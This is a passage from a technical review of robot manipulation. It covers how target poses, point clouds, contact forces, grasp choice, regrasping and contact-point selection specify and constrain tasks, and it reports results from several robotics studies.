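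The policy that learned nothing, mentioned in the first section, used Point-MAE, a standard point-cloud network that learns general features of shapes by filling in missing parts of point clouds. Dighe and Dantu had trained it further on the same kinds of objects. When they rotated the pear in small steps, very different rotations often produced similar distances between Point-MAE's embeddings, so the distance gave the policy little indication of how far it still had to turn the object.

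This fits their explanation that features for recognising a shape are poorly suited to comparing its orientations. But their own network also received the colour of each point, whereas Point-MAE received only positions. Without colour, a Rubik's cube looks the same in 24 orientations and a tuna can looks the same at every angle about its axis, so the missing colour alone could have prevented the policy from learning with these two objects. The results for the pear are better evidence for their explanation.

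Even with colour, their network had trouble with some shapes. Rotating a pair of scissors 165° about one axis shifted the embedding in almost exactly the same direction as rotating it 160° about another, because the handles and blades lined up similarly after both rotations.

The experiment does not show how well the method would work more widely. Dighe and Dantu used a separate policy for each object, tested only rotation, and did not use a real robot. They also left out mugs because the simulated fingers got stuck in the handles.

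### Predicting what each action would do

A policy has to learn in advance which actions suit which targets. A robot with a predictive model can instead test possible actions in the model before it moves. In *PointWorld*, Huang, Chao and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on about 500 hours of real and simulated robot activity.

PointWorld takes a point cloud of the whole scene and the robot's planned movement, represented as the future positions of a few hundred points on the gripper. It predicts where every point in the scene will be at each of the next ten 0.1-second steps. It doesn't need to be given information about which points form an object or what the object is made of, so it has to learn that when the gripper pushes one side of a book, the rest of the book moves too.

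A person marks the object in a camera image and chooses target positions for its points. The cost of a predicted state is

c = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − gᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is the predicted position of a marked point, gᵢ is its target and n is the number of marked points. This requires no registration, because every target belongs to a particular point and the model keeps track of the points in its own predictions.

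The planner then searches for a three-second movement of the gripper:

1. It makes 256 random variations of the current plan.
2. PointWorld predicts the result of each.
3. The planner adds up the cost over all the time steps, along with penalties for long paths and poses the arm can't reach.
4. It averages the variations, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−J/0.05), where J is its total cost.
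5. It repeats the process 20 times, starting each time from the new average.

A variation whose cost is 0.05 lower than another's therefore counts about 2.7 times as much. Because the cost includes every step, a plan that brings the points near their targets early has a lower cost than one that does so only at the end. The planner also adds a mild reward for keeping the gripper near the object, so that it explores movements that might make contact.

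A real robot arm used the same model to push a book and a tissue box, fold a scarf, place a pillow, open a microwave, close a drawer and sweep with a duster and a broom. It had no demonstrations of these tasks and succeeded in some of the ten trials for each. For the cloth and the sweeping tools, the robot started with the object already in its gripper. It planned each movement in a few seconds and didn't replan while moving.

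The predictions are still imprecise. On new recordings of real robots, the error for moving points averaged about 3 cm over one second, compared with 0.9 cm in simulation. Huang and colleagues explain that thin objects such as pens and cables are especially difficult because errors in measured depth can be as large as the object's thickness. Models trained only on real recordings often predicted that an object would stay still when the gripper pushed it, while those trained only in simulation often predicted that the background would move with the object.

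### Rope, cloth and sand

A target point cloud can describe how a rope should curve, which a target pose can't. *DefFlow*, by Singh and colleagues, traces earlier work on such targets. In 2021, Goal-Conditioned Transporter Networks used a view from above to move cables and fabrics through a series of picks and placements. DeformerNet (2022) worked with 3D shapes, but grasped the material only once and then pulled it towards the target. SculptDiff (2024) and PinchBot (2025) shaped soft material by squeezing and pinching it.

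All of these systems restricted the robot to a fixed kind of movement. Singh and colleagues wanted one policy that could also decide when to let go of a rope and grasp it somewhere else. They tried to compare their policy with PointWorld paired with a planner. PointWorld's predictions worked, but the planner couldn't find usable actions for tasks that require several kinds of movement in sequence. The successful cloth trials in *PointWorld* avoided part of this problem by starting with the cloth in the gripper.

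DefFlow instead learns from examples. The network receives recent point clouds of the scene, including points on the gripper, along with the target cloud. It predicts how every point of the gripper and the material will move over the next few time steps. A program then calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper's points where the network predicted them. The robot carries out only the gripper's part of the prediction. The material's part matters during training because nearly identical gripper movements can leave a rope in clearly different shapes.

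Singh and colleagues collected nearly 7,000 training examples by having simulated robots perform random combinations of grasps, drags, sweeps and releases, then treating each final shape as the target. Every example therefore reaches its target, and every target is physically possible, whereas a hand-drawn target might, for example, require more sand than there is on the table.

In the cloth task, the robot draped a cloth over or around a solid object. DefFlow brought the cloth's simulated particles within an average of 3 cm of the target in 49.0% of trials. The best alternative, a policy based on DeformerNet's method of grasping once and then pulling, did so in 33.3%. DefFlow's network without the material's flow reached 32.3%, so predicting how the cloth would move seems to account for most of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with 96 trials per policy, in which case chance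 would rarely produce a gap this large.

The advantage was largest for rope, where DefFlow had less than half the average error and more than twice the success rate of the next best policy. It was smaller for sand, where the overlap with the target shape (IoU) rose from 0.59 to 0.64. Singh and colleagues suggest that predicting the material's motion helps more when the starting and target shapes vary more. They tested this on several versions of a task in which a robot stacks three cubes, with about 700 demonstrations for each version. As the positions became more varied, DefFlow's success rate fell more slowly than that of the other policies. This result supports the explanation, but the task is simple and the cubes are rigid, so it doesn't show that the explanation also applies to rope and cloth.

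In demonstrations on a real robot arm, the trained policies hung a rope on a stand, draped a cloth and swept granular material into the letters L, C and S. Success rates were not reported.

### Different states that look the same

In simulation, Singh and colleagues could score an arrangement of rope or cloth by comparing each particle with its own target position. Camera images don't identify which particle is which, and two very different arrangements of a soft object can produce almost the same point cloud.

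A towel 40 cm wide, folded in half on a table, forms a rectangle 20 cm wide, with the fold along either the left or the right edge. From above, the two arrangements look nearly identical, and the Chamfer distance between them is close to zero. But the towel's side edges are at the right of the rectangle in one arrangement and at the left in the other, and points on the towel are on average 10 cm from where they would be in the other arrangement. A robot that put the fold on the wrong side would pass a test based on the visible cloud but fail one that requires particles to be within 3 cm of their targets on average.

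The difference can also affect whether an action works. A robot can open a towel with its fold on the left by lifting the upper layer at the right edge, but if the fold is on the right, there is no loose edge there to lift.

A knotted rope and an unknotted one can have nearly identical point clouds. A loose overhand knot lying on a table has three crossings, and the rope passes alternately over and under itself. If one crossing is reversed, there is no knot, and pulling the ends straightens the rope. For a rope 60 cm long and 1 cm thick, the two clouds differ only in the height of a few centimetres of rope around that crossing, so the Chamfer distance between them would be less than a millimetre. With a thin cable, errors in the depth measurements could hide the difference completely.

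On their real robot, Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to the rope's outline in the camera image and used it to fill in the points missing where the rope was hidden. This can restore the rope's path across the table, but the outline alone doesn't show which strand is on top at a crossing. To find out, the robot would need depth measurements precise enough to separate the strands, or a record of how the rope had moved before it crossed itself.

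## What does a target pose leave out about contact force?

Suppose a robot holds an eraser flat against a whiteboard. The eraser removes the ink if the robot pushes with 15 N, about the weight of 1.5 kg, but not if it barely touches the board. If this force compresses the felt by 1 mm, the eraser's pose differs by only 1 mm between the two cases, well within the tolerances of most rearrangement benchmarks. Batra and colleagues formally define a state as a list of poses, so it can't include the force.

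In *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), a humanoid robot had to erase a marked strip from a board that had been moved 3 cm closer or further away. A standard policy that imitated demonstrated movements succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and usually hovered in front of the board. A policy that measured the contact force and issued a force command succeeded in 8. A version without the force command succeeded in 4, because it could detect contact but couldn't press harder when the force was too low. Ten trials per policy is a small sample, but the hovering resulted directly from copying positions without forces.

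### How a position error becomes a force

An arm can turn a target position into a force with a control law that acts like a spring:

F = k(x∗ − x)

Here x∗ is the target position, x is the actual position, and k is the stiffness in newtons per metre. Real controllers add a damping term, which is zero when the arm is still. In free space, the force pulls the arm to its target and then disappears. If a surface blocks the way, the arm stops short of its target and keeps pushing against the surface.

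Suppose two robot arms have the same target, 2 mm behind the surface of a rigid board. Both stop at the surface, but a stiff arm with k = 20,000 N/m presses with 40 N, while a soft arm with k = 500 N/m presses with 1 N.

A designer could produce 15 N by placing the target 0.75 mm behind the surface for the stiff arm and 30 mm behind it for the soft one. This works only if the robot knows where the board is.

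| Actual position of the board | Force from the stiff arm | Force from the soft arm |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 15 N | 15 N |
| 1 mm closer | 35 N | 15.5 N |
| 1 mm further away | 0 N (no contact) | 14.5 N |

The soft arm tolerates small errors much better, although its force would also fall to zero if the board were 3 cm further away. The soft arm is also less accurate along the board. If friction pulls on the eraser with 5 N, the soft arm ends up 1 cm off its path and the stiff arm only 0.25 mm. For wiping, the robot should therefore follow positions closely along the board but control the force perpendicular to it.

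### Force in some directions, position in others

In the early 1980s, researchers developed a way to specify such tasks. Mason's *Compliance and Force Control for Computer-Controlled Manipulators* (1981) based a theory of force control on formal models of the robot and the geometry of the task. Asada's *Introduction to Robotics*, an MIT course text, explains that Mason distinguished natural constraints, which physics imposes, from artificial constraints, which express the goals of the task.

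For the eraser, let x and y run along the board and z point into it. Ignoring friction, the constraints are:

| Direction | Natural constraint | Artificial constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along x and y | No force | Position on the wiping path |
| Movement along z | The board blocks movement | Force of 15 N |
| Rotation about x and y | The eraser lies flat | No torque, so the pressure stays centred |
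| Rotation about z | No torque | Angle of the eraser |

A target pose specifies six numbers, but the board already determines three of them. The artificial constraints replace those three with a force and two torques.

Raibert and Craig, in *Hybrid Position/Force Control of Manipulators* (1981), built a controller for goals of this kind. A selection vector marks each direction with 1 for force control or 0 for position control. For the eraser it is

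S = [0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0]

with the three movements first and then the three rotations. The controller repeats three steps:

1. It converts the sensor readings into the frame of the task and subtracts them from the desired positions and forces.
2. It keeps the force errors where S is 1 and the position errors where S is 0.
3. It converts both sets of errors into joint torques and adds them together.

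The method controls either position or force in each direction of the task, but every joint can contribute to both. Raibert and Craig tested it with two joints of an arm pressing against a movable table. They controlled the force perpendicular to the table's surface and the position along it.

Some robots are still given a target force along with a path. In *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026), a robot wiped a board along a planned path while its controller aimed for a force of 15 N perpendicular to the surface. The measured force fluctuated with friction and changes in the contact between tool and board.

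Someone has to choose the frame and decide which directions need force control. This is easy for a flat board, but it can be difficult in less structured surroundings, according to *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey by Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) of robots that use force and touch. Featherstone (1999) showed that some movements with several contacts at once, which are common in assembly, don't fit Raibert and Craig's scheme at all. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a policy that learns to choose between pose and force control in each direction as it works. This makes training harder, because a force command has no effect in a direction where the policy has chosen pose control, and vice versa.

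### Specifying how the arm should yield

Hogan, in *Impedance Control* (1985), argued that controlling position or force alone is inadequate for manipulation in general. Along any one direction, a robot can impose a force on an object or impose a movement, but not both, because the object's response determines the other. Hogan proposed that the controller should also set the relation between the two. In the notation of Shan and colleagues, with e as the difference between desired and actual position, the relation is

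F = Ke + Bė + Më

where ė and ë are the first and second rates of change of e. K is the stiffness, B is the damping, which resists fast movement, and M is the apparent mass. At rest, only the spring term remains.

Impedance control therefore keeps the target pose and adds a stiffness, K. The designer can make the arm soft towards the board and stiff along it by choosing a different K for each direction. But the force still depends on where the board is, whereas a hybrid controller measures the force and corrects it.

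Hogan also wrote that position control alone is enough for spray-painting and welding, where contact forces are negligible. Drilling and grinding are at the other extreme, because the tool does mechanical work on the material and the material pushes back.

Many commercial arms accept only position commands. Admittance control suits them because the robot measures the contact force and calculates how far to yield. Shan and colleagues note that this usually needs a force sensor, while impedance control can work without one. In their table of recent learned systems, only a small minority give the controller a desired force. Most give it only a movement, so the force depends on settings chosen in advance.

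Verbal instructions can also include information about force. In *Compliance for Free* (2026), a robot arm is told to wipe a mark "normally" or "firmly", and its policy can adjust the arm's stiffness. A trial succeeds if at least half the ink is gone, so the experiment tests the effect of the contact rather than the eraser's pose.

### Equal scores with different forces

*ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 36 everyday tasks in which contact matters, with 3D-printed objects that any laboratory can make. Plastic springs inside the objects set how strongly they resist, so two outlets can look alike but need different forces. The printed outlets needed 8.04 to 29.26 N, and the two real outlets measured needed 5.24 to 37.18 N.

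This difference can change the outcome even when the target is exact. Suppose an arm with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m aims for the fully inserted pose, and the resistance stays at its maximum until the end. The arm stops about 0.4 mm short with the loosest printed outlet and 1.5 mm short with the tightest. If the tolerance is 1 mm, it succeeds in the loosest outlet but fails in the tightest. Aiming deeper would solve this, but it would also make the arm push harder when the pins miss the holes.

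Xiang and colleagues tested four policies on a real arm, with 100 demonstrations and 30 trials for each task. Diffusion Policy and π0.5 used only a camera on the wrist. Reactive Diffusion Policy and FTP-1 extended those policies with touch sensors in the fingertips. The camera policies attempted six tasks, and the touch policies attempted the four that suited the sensors.

In one task, the robot had to turn a doorknob and open the door by at least 5°. A wrist sensor recorded the largest force in each trial.

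| Policy | Touch sensing | Successes in 30 trials | Trials with a peak force above 40 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | 30 | 7% |
| Diffusion Policy | No | 30 | 10% |
| FTP-1 | Yes | 29 | 43% |
| Reactive Diffusion Policy | Yes | 29 | 63% |

The door's final angle doesn't distinguish these policies, although one of them exceeded 40 N nine times as often as another. When the robot had to thread a nut onto a screw, π0.5 and FTP-1 also succeeded equally often, 14 times each, but the force exceeded 40 N in 27% of trials with π0.5 and 83% with FTP-1. Whether a 40 N peak damages anything depends on the object, but a robot that often reaches that force has less margin for error.

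Some final states are also hard to recognise from geometry. A tight screw looks the same as one that is not quite tight, so Xiang and colleagues checked tightness by trying to turn the screw. The camera policies often kept tightening a screw that was already tight. With the charger, they sometimes stopped when it was only partly inserted, and sometimes kept pushing when the pins had missed the holes. The best policy inserted the charger in only 6 of 30 trials.

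### Why touch sensing didn't reliably help

Across the four shared tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 120 trials and FTP-1, its extension with touch, in 50. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 40 and Reactive Diffusion Policy, which also uses touch, in 33. Xiang and colleagues give several reasons why the touch policies did worse. The sensors covered only the inner surface of the fingertips, so they missed collisions with the back of a finger. The human demonstrators had used touch to search for the outlet's holes, but the policies didn't learn to do this. The policies also responded to the wrong signals. For example, when a hex key slipped in the gripper, both touch policies tended to stop as if the screw were tight.

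Reactive Diffusion Policy adapted better than the other three policies when a doorknob had to turn further than in training. Its training door opened after a 60° turn, and Xiang and colleagues then tried doors that looked identical but needed about 72° or 80°. It succeeded in 80% of trials at 72° and 53% at 80° because it turned the knob further when the door didn't open. The other policies turned the knob about as far as before, and their success rates fell by half at 72° and almost to zero at 80°.

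*Touch begins where vision ends* (Zhao, Haldar and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from touch. Its system, ViTaL, uses a vision-language model to bring the gripper near an object, then switches to a local policy that relies on a wrist camera and touch. It succeeded in 37 of 40 trials of inserting a plug, inserting a USB connector, swiping a card and putting a key in a lock. Removing touch lowered success by 40% on average.

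Practice may explain part of the difference. The policies in ContactBench only imitated demonstrations, whereas ViTaL's local policy also practised each task on the robot for 45 minutes. Before practising, it succeeded in 21 of the 40 trials. An older policy that used touch but learned only by imitation succeeded in 19, and a similar policy without touch in 14. But the robots, sensors and tasks differed from ContactBench's, so the comparison can't establish that practice was the cause.

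### Including force in the goal

A robot can measure force accurately and still lack information about how much force the task needs. *ForceWAM* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making force part of the goal. One network, trained on successful demonstrations, predicts the next camera images and the next 16 readings of force and torque. A second network uses these predictions as its goal, compares them with the current readings, and chooses movements.

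In the sliding task, the robot had to drag a tool along the centre of a force scale while aiming for 10 N. A trial succeeded only if the robot completed the path and met the force criterion of 5 to 15 N. Xu and colleagues trained four versions of the second network with different parts of the predicted future, but all four still measured the actual force.

| Predicted future | Sliding | Flipping a box | Placing a ring on a pole |
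|---|---|---|---|
| Images and forces | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Images only | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| Forces only | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| None | 15% | 30% | 50% |

For sliding, measuring the force helped little without a desired force to compare it with. The desired force helped just as little without the images, which show where the tool should go. Ring placement depended less on predicted forces, probably because the pole guides the ring once the two are aligned.

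The second network also needed training data showing how forces respond to movement. Xu and colleagues recorded 200 episodes per task family in which the robot pressed, slid and released without trying to complete the task. Adding these recordings raised the success rate at sliding from 40% to 85%. Successful demonstrations mostly show forces close to the right value, so they contain few examples of recovering from a force that is too high or too low.

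### A geometric approach with a force-guided finish

Another option is to use geometry to reach the right place and force feedback to complete the contact. In *Semantics-to-Contact* (Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model marks the target in a camera image, as in AnyPlace, and a motion planner moves the arm close to it. A learned policy then makes small corrections using wrist cameras and force readings. The policy trains on the real robot, and a person takes over when it gets stuck or acts unsafely.

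The system succeeded in 94% of trials across six insertion tasks in the setting where it trained. Qiao and colleagues then tested two of the tasks under difficult conditions, with either strong sunlight, a red tablecloth and shifted positions, or clutter around the objects. The full system succeeded in 14 to 16 of 20 trials per task, while the system without the contact stage failed in every trial.

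A target pose could still be enough for insertion, since the first stage supplied only a rough position from one marked point rather than a precise pose. The geometric stage also contributed less than the contact stage. When Qiao and colleagues removed the geometric stage, the robot still succeeded in 10 to 13 of 20 trials.

### A force limit for assembly

Semantics-to-Contact uses force as feedback but doesn't give the policy a desired force or a limit. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, kept a pose-based reward and added a maximum force, F_max, which the user can change without retraining the policy. During training in simulation, the policy loses reward whenever the contact force F exceeds the limit:

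penalty = β max(0, ‖F‖ − F_max)

where β sets how much the excess matters. The policy moves the arm through a spring-like controller, and training varies the controller's stiffness. With a stiffer arm, the policy learns to choose targets closer to the gripper, so that the force stays low.

Noseworthy and colleagues compared FORGE with IndustReal, an earlier method whose policies don't measure force. Each figure comes from 45 trials on a real robot, with errors of up to 5 mm in the estimated position of the fixed part.

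| Task | IndustReal | FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting an 8 mm peg | 82% | 84% |
| Fitting a gear | 87% | 98% |
| Threading a nut | 36% | 69% |

The difference for the peg is far too small to matter, although FORGE's average peak force was lower (13 N against 21 N). Force made a clear difference for the nut, which slips easily in the gripper when the robot pushes too hard. FORGE's success with the nut fell to 40% without force measurements.

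Noseworthy and colleagues also tested a plastic buckle that needs 15 N to snap shut. The robot started with a limit of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt until the policy detected that the buckle had closed. The buckle closed in all ten runs, nine times on the third attempt, when the limit was 17.5 N. The policy failed to detect the closure in two runs.

When the robot instead used a high limit from the beginning and started from more varied positions, it succeeded in only 6 of 10 trials, because the buckle slipped in the gripper. The right limit changes during the task, since the robot should push gently until the parts are aligned and only then push hard.

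### Which tasks need a stated force?

Precise poses are often enough for insertion. Without measuring force, IndustReal inserted pegs almost as reliably as FORGE, and TAX-DPD inserted most of its connectors with purely geometric goals. A socket guides the part and stops it at the bottom, so a range of forces can lead to the same correct result. But the arm still needs a suitable stiffness. IndustReal's policies didn't adapt to contact, so the forces depended on how carefully someone had tuned the controller.

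The target pose can serve as the test of success for a snap-fit buckle, as it can for the key in the lock, if the tolerance is tight enough. The buckle's clips can't reach the closed pose without snapping into place. But the pose doesn't specify how much force the robot should use or when.

When a robot wipes a surface or tightens a screw, the final pose can be nearly the same whether or not the robot used the right force. Similarly, a threaded nut and a loose one can differ in position by less than a millimetre, according to Noseworthy and colleagues.

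| Task | Force information needed in addition to the pose |
|---|---|
| Putting a book on an open shelf | Usually none beyond ordinary arm settings |
| Inserting a peg with some clearance | A suitable stiffness, and force feedback if the estimated pose is poor |
| Closing a buckle or using a tight outlet | Enough force to overcome the resistance, applied only after alignment |
| Threading a nut | A low force limit, feedback, and a check that the threads have engaged |
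| Wiping a board | A desired force or range along the whole path |
| Tightening a screw | A desired torque, or a test that the screw no longer turns |

A desired force can be a range, such as the 5 to 15 N that was acceptable for sliding. For an unfamiliar outlet, the necessary force may be unknown in advance. The robot can start with a low limit and raise it, as in the buckle experiment, but it needs a reliable way to tell whether the outlet is tight or the plug has missed its holes.

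## Does the target determine where the robot should take hold?

The target rules out some grasps but rarely leaves only one. A target pose for a mug contains no information about the gripper, but the gripper is still holding the mug when it arrives. With a poor grasp, the hand may then collide with the rack or need to be somewhere the arm can't reach.

### One motion of the mug, many poses of the hand

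If the mug doesn't slip, the earlier formula G∗ = TG gives the hand's final pose for any grasp:

T_place = T T_grasp

where T_grasp is the hand's pose when it closes on the mug, and T_place is its pose when the mug reaches the target. T is the same for every grasp, but T_grasp is not, so each grasp leads to a different final hand pose.

The mug from the first section now stands on the table, with its axes parallel to the world's and the centre of its base at (20, 40, 0), in centimetres. It has to hang with the peg through its handle, the handle pointing up and the centre of its base at (50, 15, 24).

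If the gripper comes from above and pinches the rim opposite the handle, its fingertips are at about (16, 40, 9). T moves them to (50, 24, 20), about 11 cm from the peg, and turns the hand so that it points horizontally at the open end of the mug. The hand is clear of the peg and can back away after letting go.

If the robot instead holds the handle with one finger through the opening, that finger is at (26, 40, 5), and T takes it to (50, 20, 30). The peg has to pass through that point, so the robot can't hang the mug with this grip.

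The robot could also grip the wall from the side opposite the handle. This leaves the handle free, but the hand ends up under the mug, pointing straight up. The mug is only 20 cm above the table, which is too little room for many hands and wrists, so whether this grasp works depends on the robot as well as the target.

### How much does the grasp matter?

A grasp has to work at both the starting pose and the target pose, which means the arm must be able to reach the required hand pose at each without a collision. In *Learning from Planned Data to Improve Robotic Pick-and-Place Planning Efficiency* (2025), Qin, Wan and colleagues call this a shared grasp and note that most candidate grasps fail this test for arbitrary pairs of poses.

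Suppose a program samples 200 grasps for the mug. Of these, 70 work while the mug stands on the table and 50 work at the peg, but only 9 work in both places. A robot that chooses at random among the 70, without considering the peg, has a 13% chance of picking one that also works at the peg.

*Execution-Aware Pre-Execution Ranking for Grasp-Conditioned Robotic Placement* (Liu, Patamia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in simulation. An arm had to move cans, mugs and boxes to fixed target poses, with up to two obstacles in the way. Each target came with about 25 grasps, all already tested for picking up and lifting the object successfully. A trial succeeded if the object was in the right pose after the arm released it and it settled.

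For 49% of the targets, none of the grasps succeeded. The table covers the other 959 targets.

| How the program chose the grasp | First choice succeeded | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | Under 0.001 s |
| The arm can reach the final hand pose | 33% | 0.03 s |
| The arm can reach it, and the hand doesn't collide there | 55% | 0.7 s |
| A motion planner finds a complete path (quickest path first) | 60% | 32 s |
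| A trained network ranks the grasps | 80% | 0.03 s |

The objects and targets were the same in every row, so the rise from 28% to 80% came entirely from choosing better grasps. If the targets with no workable grasp count as failures, the rates fall to 14% and 40%. With a larger set of grasps to choose from, the robot might have reached some of those targets.

The planner did worse than the network because a clear path doesn't guarantee that the object will stay in place after release. The network estimates the probability that a path exists and the probability that the placement then succeeds, and multiplies the two. It receives a point cloud of the scene that includes a virtual copy of the object at its target. It also receives the object's pose relative to the hand. Without that pose, first-choice success on the validation scenes fell from 81% to 65%.

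Each scene had eight possible targets. When any of the eight was acceptable, at least one combination of grasp and target worked in 98% of scenes, compared with 51% of cases when the target was fixed. Specifying a single target pose can therefore make a task much harder than necessary if other poses would also meet the goal.

### Searching for a grasp that fits

The simplest way to find a suitable grasp is rejection sampling: proposing candidates and discarding those that fail a test. In AnyPlace's simulations, one network proposes grasps and another proposes placements. The program computes T_place for a pair and discards the pair if the robot can't carry it out. If 9 of 200 grasps work, as in the invented count, a program that tests them in random order needs about 20 tests on average to find one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search can be difficult and slow on a real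 robot.

Qin, Wan and colleagues reduce the number of tests by treating placement as picking in reverse. Their network gives each grasp a penalty at a given object pose, and the penalty is low if the grasp is likely to work there. The program adds the penalties at the starting and target poses and tries the grasps with the lowest totals first. The network only has to learn about one pose at a time, which takes less data than learning about pairs of poses.

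If the target is flexible, a program can choose the grasp and the placement together. Shanthi and Hermans (2024), in *Pick and Place Planning is Better than Pick Planning then Place Planning*, do this by maximising the probability that the grasp succeeds times the probability that the placement succeeds with that grasp. For example, a hand holding a box from above can lower it between neighbouring objects, whereas a hand holding it from the side would hit them. But to place the box behind a tall can, the arm may need to hold it from the side. *A Robust Placeability Metric for Model-Free Unified Pick-and-Place Reasoning* (2025) describes a related method that scores each placement partly by whether good grasps would still be reachable and free of collisions there.

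Shanthi and Hermans tested their method on a real arm with a multi-fingered hand. The target was a table corner that the arm couldn't reach, with four to seven other objects on the table, so the robot had to place each object as close to the corner as possible. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs. A version that chose the grasp before the placement picked objects up about as often but placed them successfully less often, mainly because the chosen grasp left no feasible placement. Any placement on the table that left all objects upright counted as a success, so the experiment shows the benefit of planning the grasp and placement together when the target can move, whereas with a fixed target only the grasp can change.

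### Putting the object down and taking hold again

Sometimes no single grasp works for both the starting pose and the target pose. If the mug starts upside down, the table covers the rim, so the robot can't use the rim grip that suits the peg. It could hold the mug by the wall, turn it over, set it down and then pick it up by the rim, which roboticists call regrasping.

Tournassoud, Lozano-Pérez and Mazer (1987), in *Regrasping*, automated this for Handey, a robot system that, according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, needed only a geometric description of a pick-and-place task. Their planner works in four steps:

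1. It lists the ways in which two flat fingers can hold the object, for example by a pair of parallel faces.
2. It lists the faces on which the object can rest without tipping over.
3. For each combination of grasp and resting face, it computes the angles at which the hand avoids collisions and the arm's joints stay within their limits.
4. It starts from the grasp needed at the end and works backwards. It looks for a resting pose that allows this grasp, then for other grasps that the same resting pose allows, and continues until it reaches the initial grasp.

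In one example, nearby objects restricted how the robot could first grasp an L-shaped part. The robot put the part on the table, took hold of it differently and completed the assembly. The planner assumed that the arm would always have a clear path between poses.

A newer planner adjusts the intermediate poses gradually instead of searching through a table. Qin, Wan and Harada (2026), in *Differentiable Object Pose Connectivity Metrics for Regrasp Sequence Optimization*, score how well two object poses A and B connect with

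Q(A, B) = −α log Σ_g exp(−(E(A, g) + E(B, g)) / α)

where E(A, g) is the penalty for grasp g at pose A, and α controls the smoothing. Q is low when many grasps have low penalties at both poses. The planner shifts and turns the intermediate poses on the table to lower the sum of Q over all steps of the sequence. If it can't find a valid sequence with one intermediate pose, it tries two, and so on up to five.

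The sum can mislead because a very easy step can offset an impossible one. Qin and colleagues therefore add a penalty for differences between successive steps. In a test with a mug, they took the 100 best-scoring intermediate poses for each of ten problems. With the penalty, 84% of these poses allowed a usable grasp on both sides, compared with 38% without it.

A harder test used 50 problems per object, each needing at least one regrasp. The planner found a valid sequence in at least 94% of problems for a toy bunny but only 10% for the mug. Qin and colleagues suggest that the number of resting poses may explain the difference. The bunny can rest stably in seven ways and the mug in only two, so the robot has fewer ways to set the mug down and change its grip.

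These planners need a full model of the object, but *FlipToSee* predicts resting faces from a single view. In simulation, its first proposal was a stable new resting face in 90% of trials with household objects. These trials didn't test whether a robot could grasp the object and turn it over. In a demonstration on a real arm, separate programs checked the grasps and motions, a person chose among the feasible proposals, and the robot turned over an L-shaped block twice. The purpose was to show hidden surfaces to a camera rather than to reach a target pose, but a regrasp planner needs the same kind of proposals.

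A robot can also create new resting poses. In *Learning to Regrasp by Learning to Place* (Cheng, Mo and Shao, 2021), a robot moves a mug into position, props a spoon against it and then takes hold of the spoon differently. A robot with two arms can instead pass the object from one hand to the other, as Saut, Gharbi and colleagues describe in *Planning pick-and-place tasks with two-hand regrasping*.

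### Where to push

A robot that pushes an object has to choose a contact point instead of a grasp, and it may need to change that point several times. Pushing a book in line with its center slides it straight, while pushing near a corner also turns it. To turn the book a quarter turn on the spot, the robot might push one corner and then the opposite one. The first push moves the book away from its target position, and the second brings it back.

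HACMan, the pushing method described earlier, learns both the contact point and the movement that follows. *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (Xie, Xiang et al., 2026) divides the work between a trained policy and a controller. The policy receives points on the object's surface, their point flow to the target, and each point's distance from nearby obstacles. It outputs a contact point and an intermediate pose for the object.

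The controller then plans how to move the robot's fingertip by simulating the next few moments of contact. It carries out the first action of the best plan and replans about 100 times a second. After a number of these cycles, the policy chooses a new contact point and intermediate pose.

In practice, the policy considers only some of the possible intermediate poses. In one version, it sets how much weight the controller gives to position and to orientation. If all the weight is on position, the robot first brings the object to the right place and ignores its angle. In the other version, the policy chooses from a short list of poses prepared in advance.

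Xie and colleagues tested the method on pushing letter-shaped blocks to target poses in simulation. It succeeded in 100% of trials with the letters used in training and 99.7% with new letters. When the policy chose only the contact point and the controller aimed directly for the final pose, success fell to 21%. The robot usually ran out of time because it kept making pushes that reduced the immediate error but did little to complete the task. A controller given only the final pose, with no suggested contact point, never succeeded with a T-shaped block.

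On a real arm, the full method succeeded in 100% of trials with the training letters and 95% with new ones. The controller without a policy again failed every time with the T. A policy that output the fingertip's movements directly succeeded in 35% of trials. The final target was available in all these comparisons, so the failures came from lacking a workable way to reach it.

A robot can also choose contact points without learning. *Simultaneous Contact Selection and Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation with Cascaded Optimization* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples candidate points on the object and uses a simplified model of contact to predict the effect of pushing at each. A second program then plans the arm's movement to the best points. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason why a goal pose isn't enough. Without an active choice of contact point,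 a controller that starts from a poor position tends to get stuck on a plan it can't improve with small changes.

### When the grasp is part of the purpose

After a robot hangs up a mug and lets go, how it gripped the mug usually no longer matters. In a handover or when the robot uses a tool, the robot is still holding the object at the target pose, so the grasp is part of the result.

Suppose a robot has to hand a knife to a person. The target pose can specify that the handle points towards the person, but the robot could reach this pose while holding the handle, leaving the person only the blade to take. Similarly, a target pose can place the head of a hammer exactly on a nail while the robot holds the hammer by its head, which would make it hard to swing.

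Cheng and colleagues therefore make a grasp the goal. Given the grasp that the next task needs, their planner finds a sequence of placements that leads to it. They give knives and spatulas as examples of tools that a robot may have to put down and pick up several times before it can use them. Shanthi and Hermans suggest training a network to predict whether a grasp suits a later task, such as a handover. A planner could use this prediction alongside its other tests.

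Even when the robot lets go, the grasp can have effects that the final pose doesn't show. The rim grip suits the peg, but it puts a finger inside a clean mug. Someone about to drink from the mug might prefer a grip on the outside, although the target pose would be the same.

### One goal for different hands

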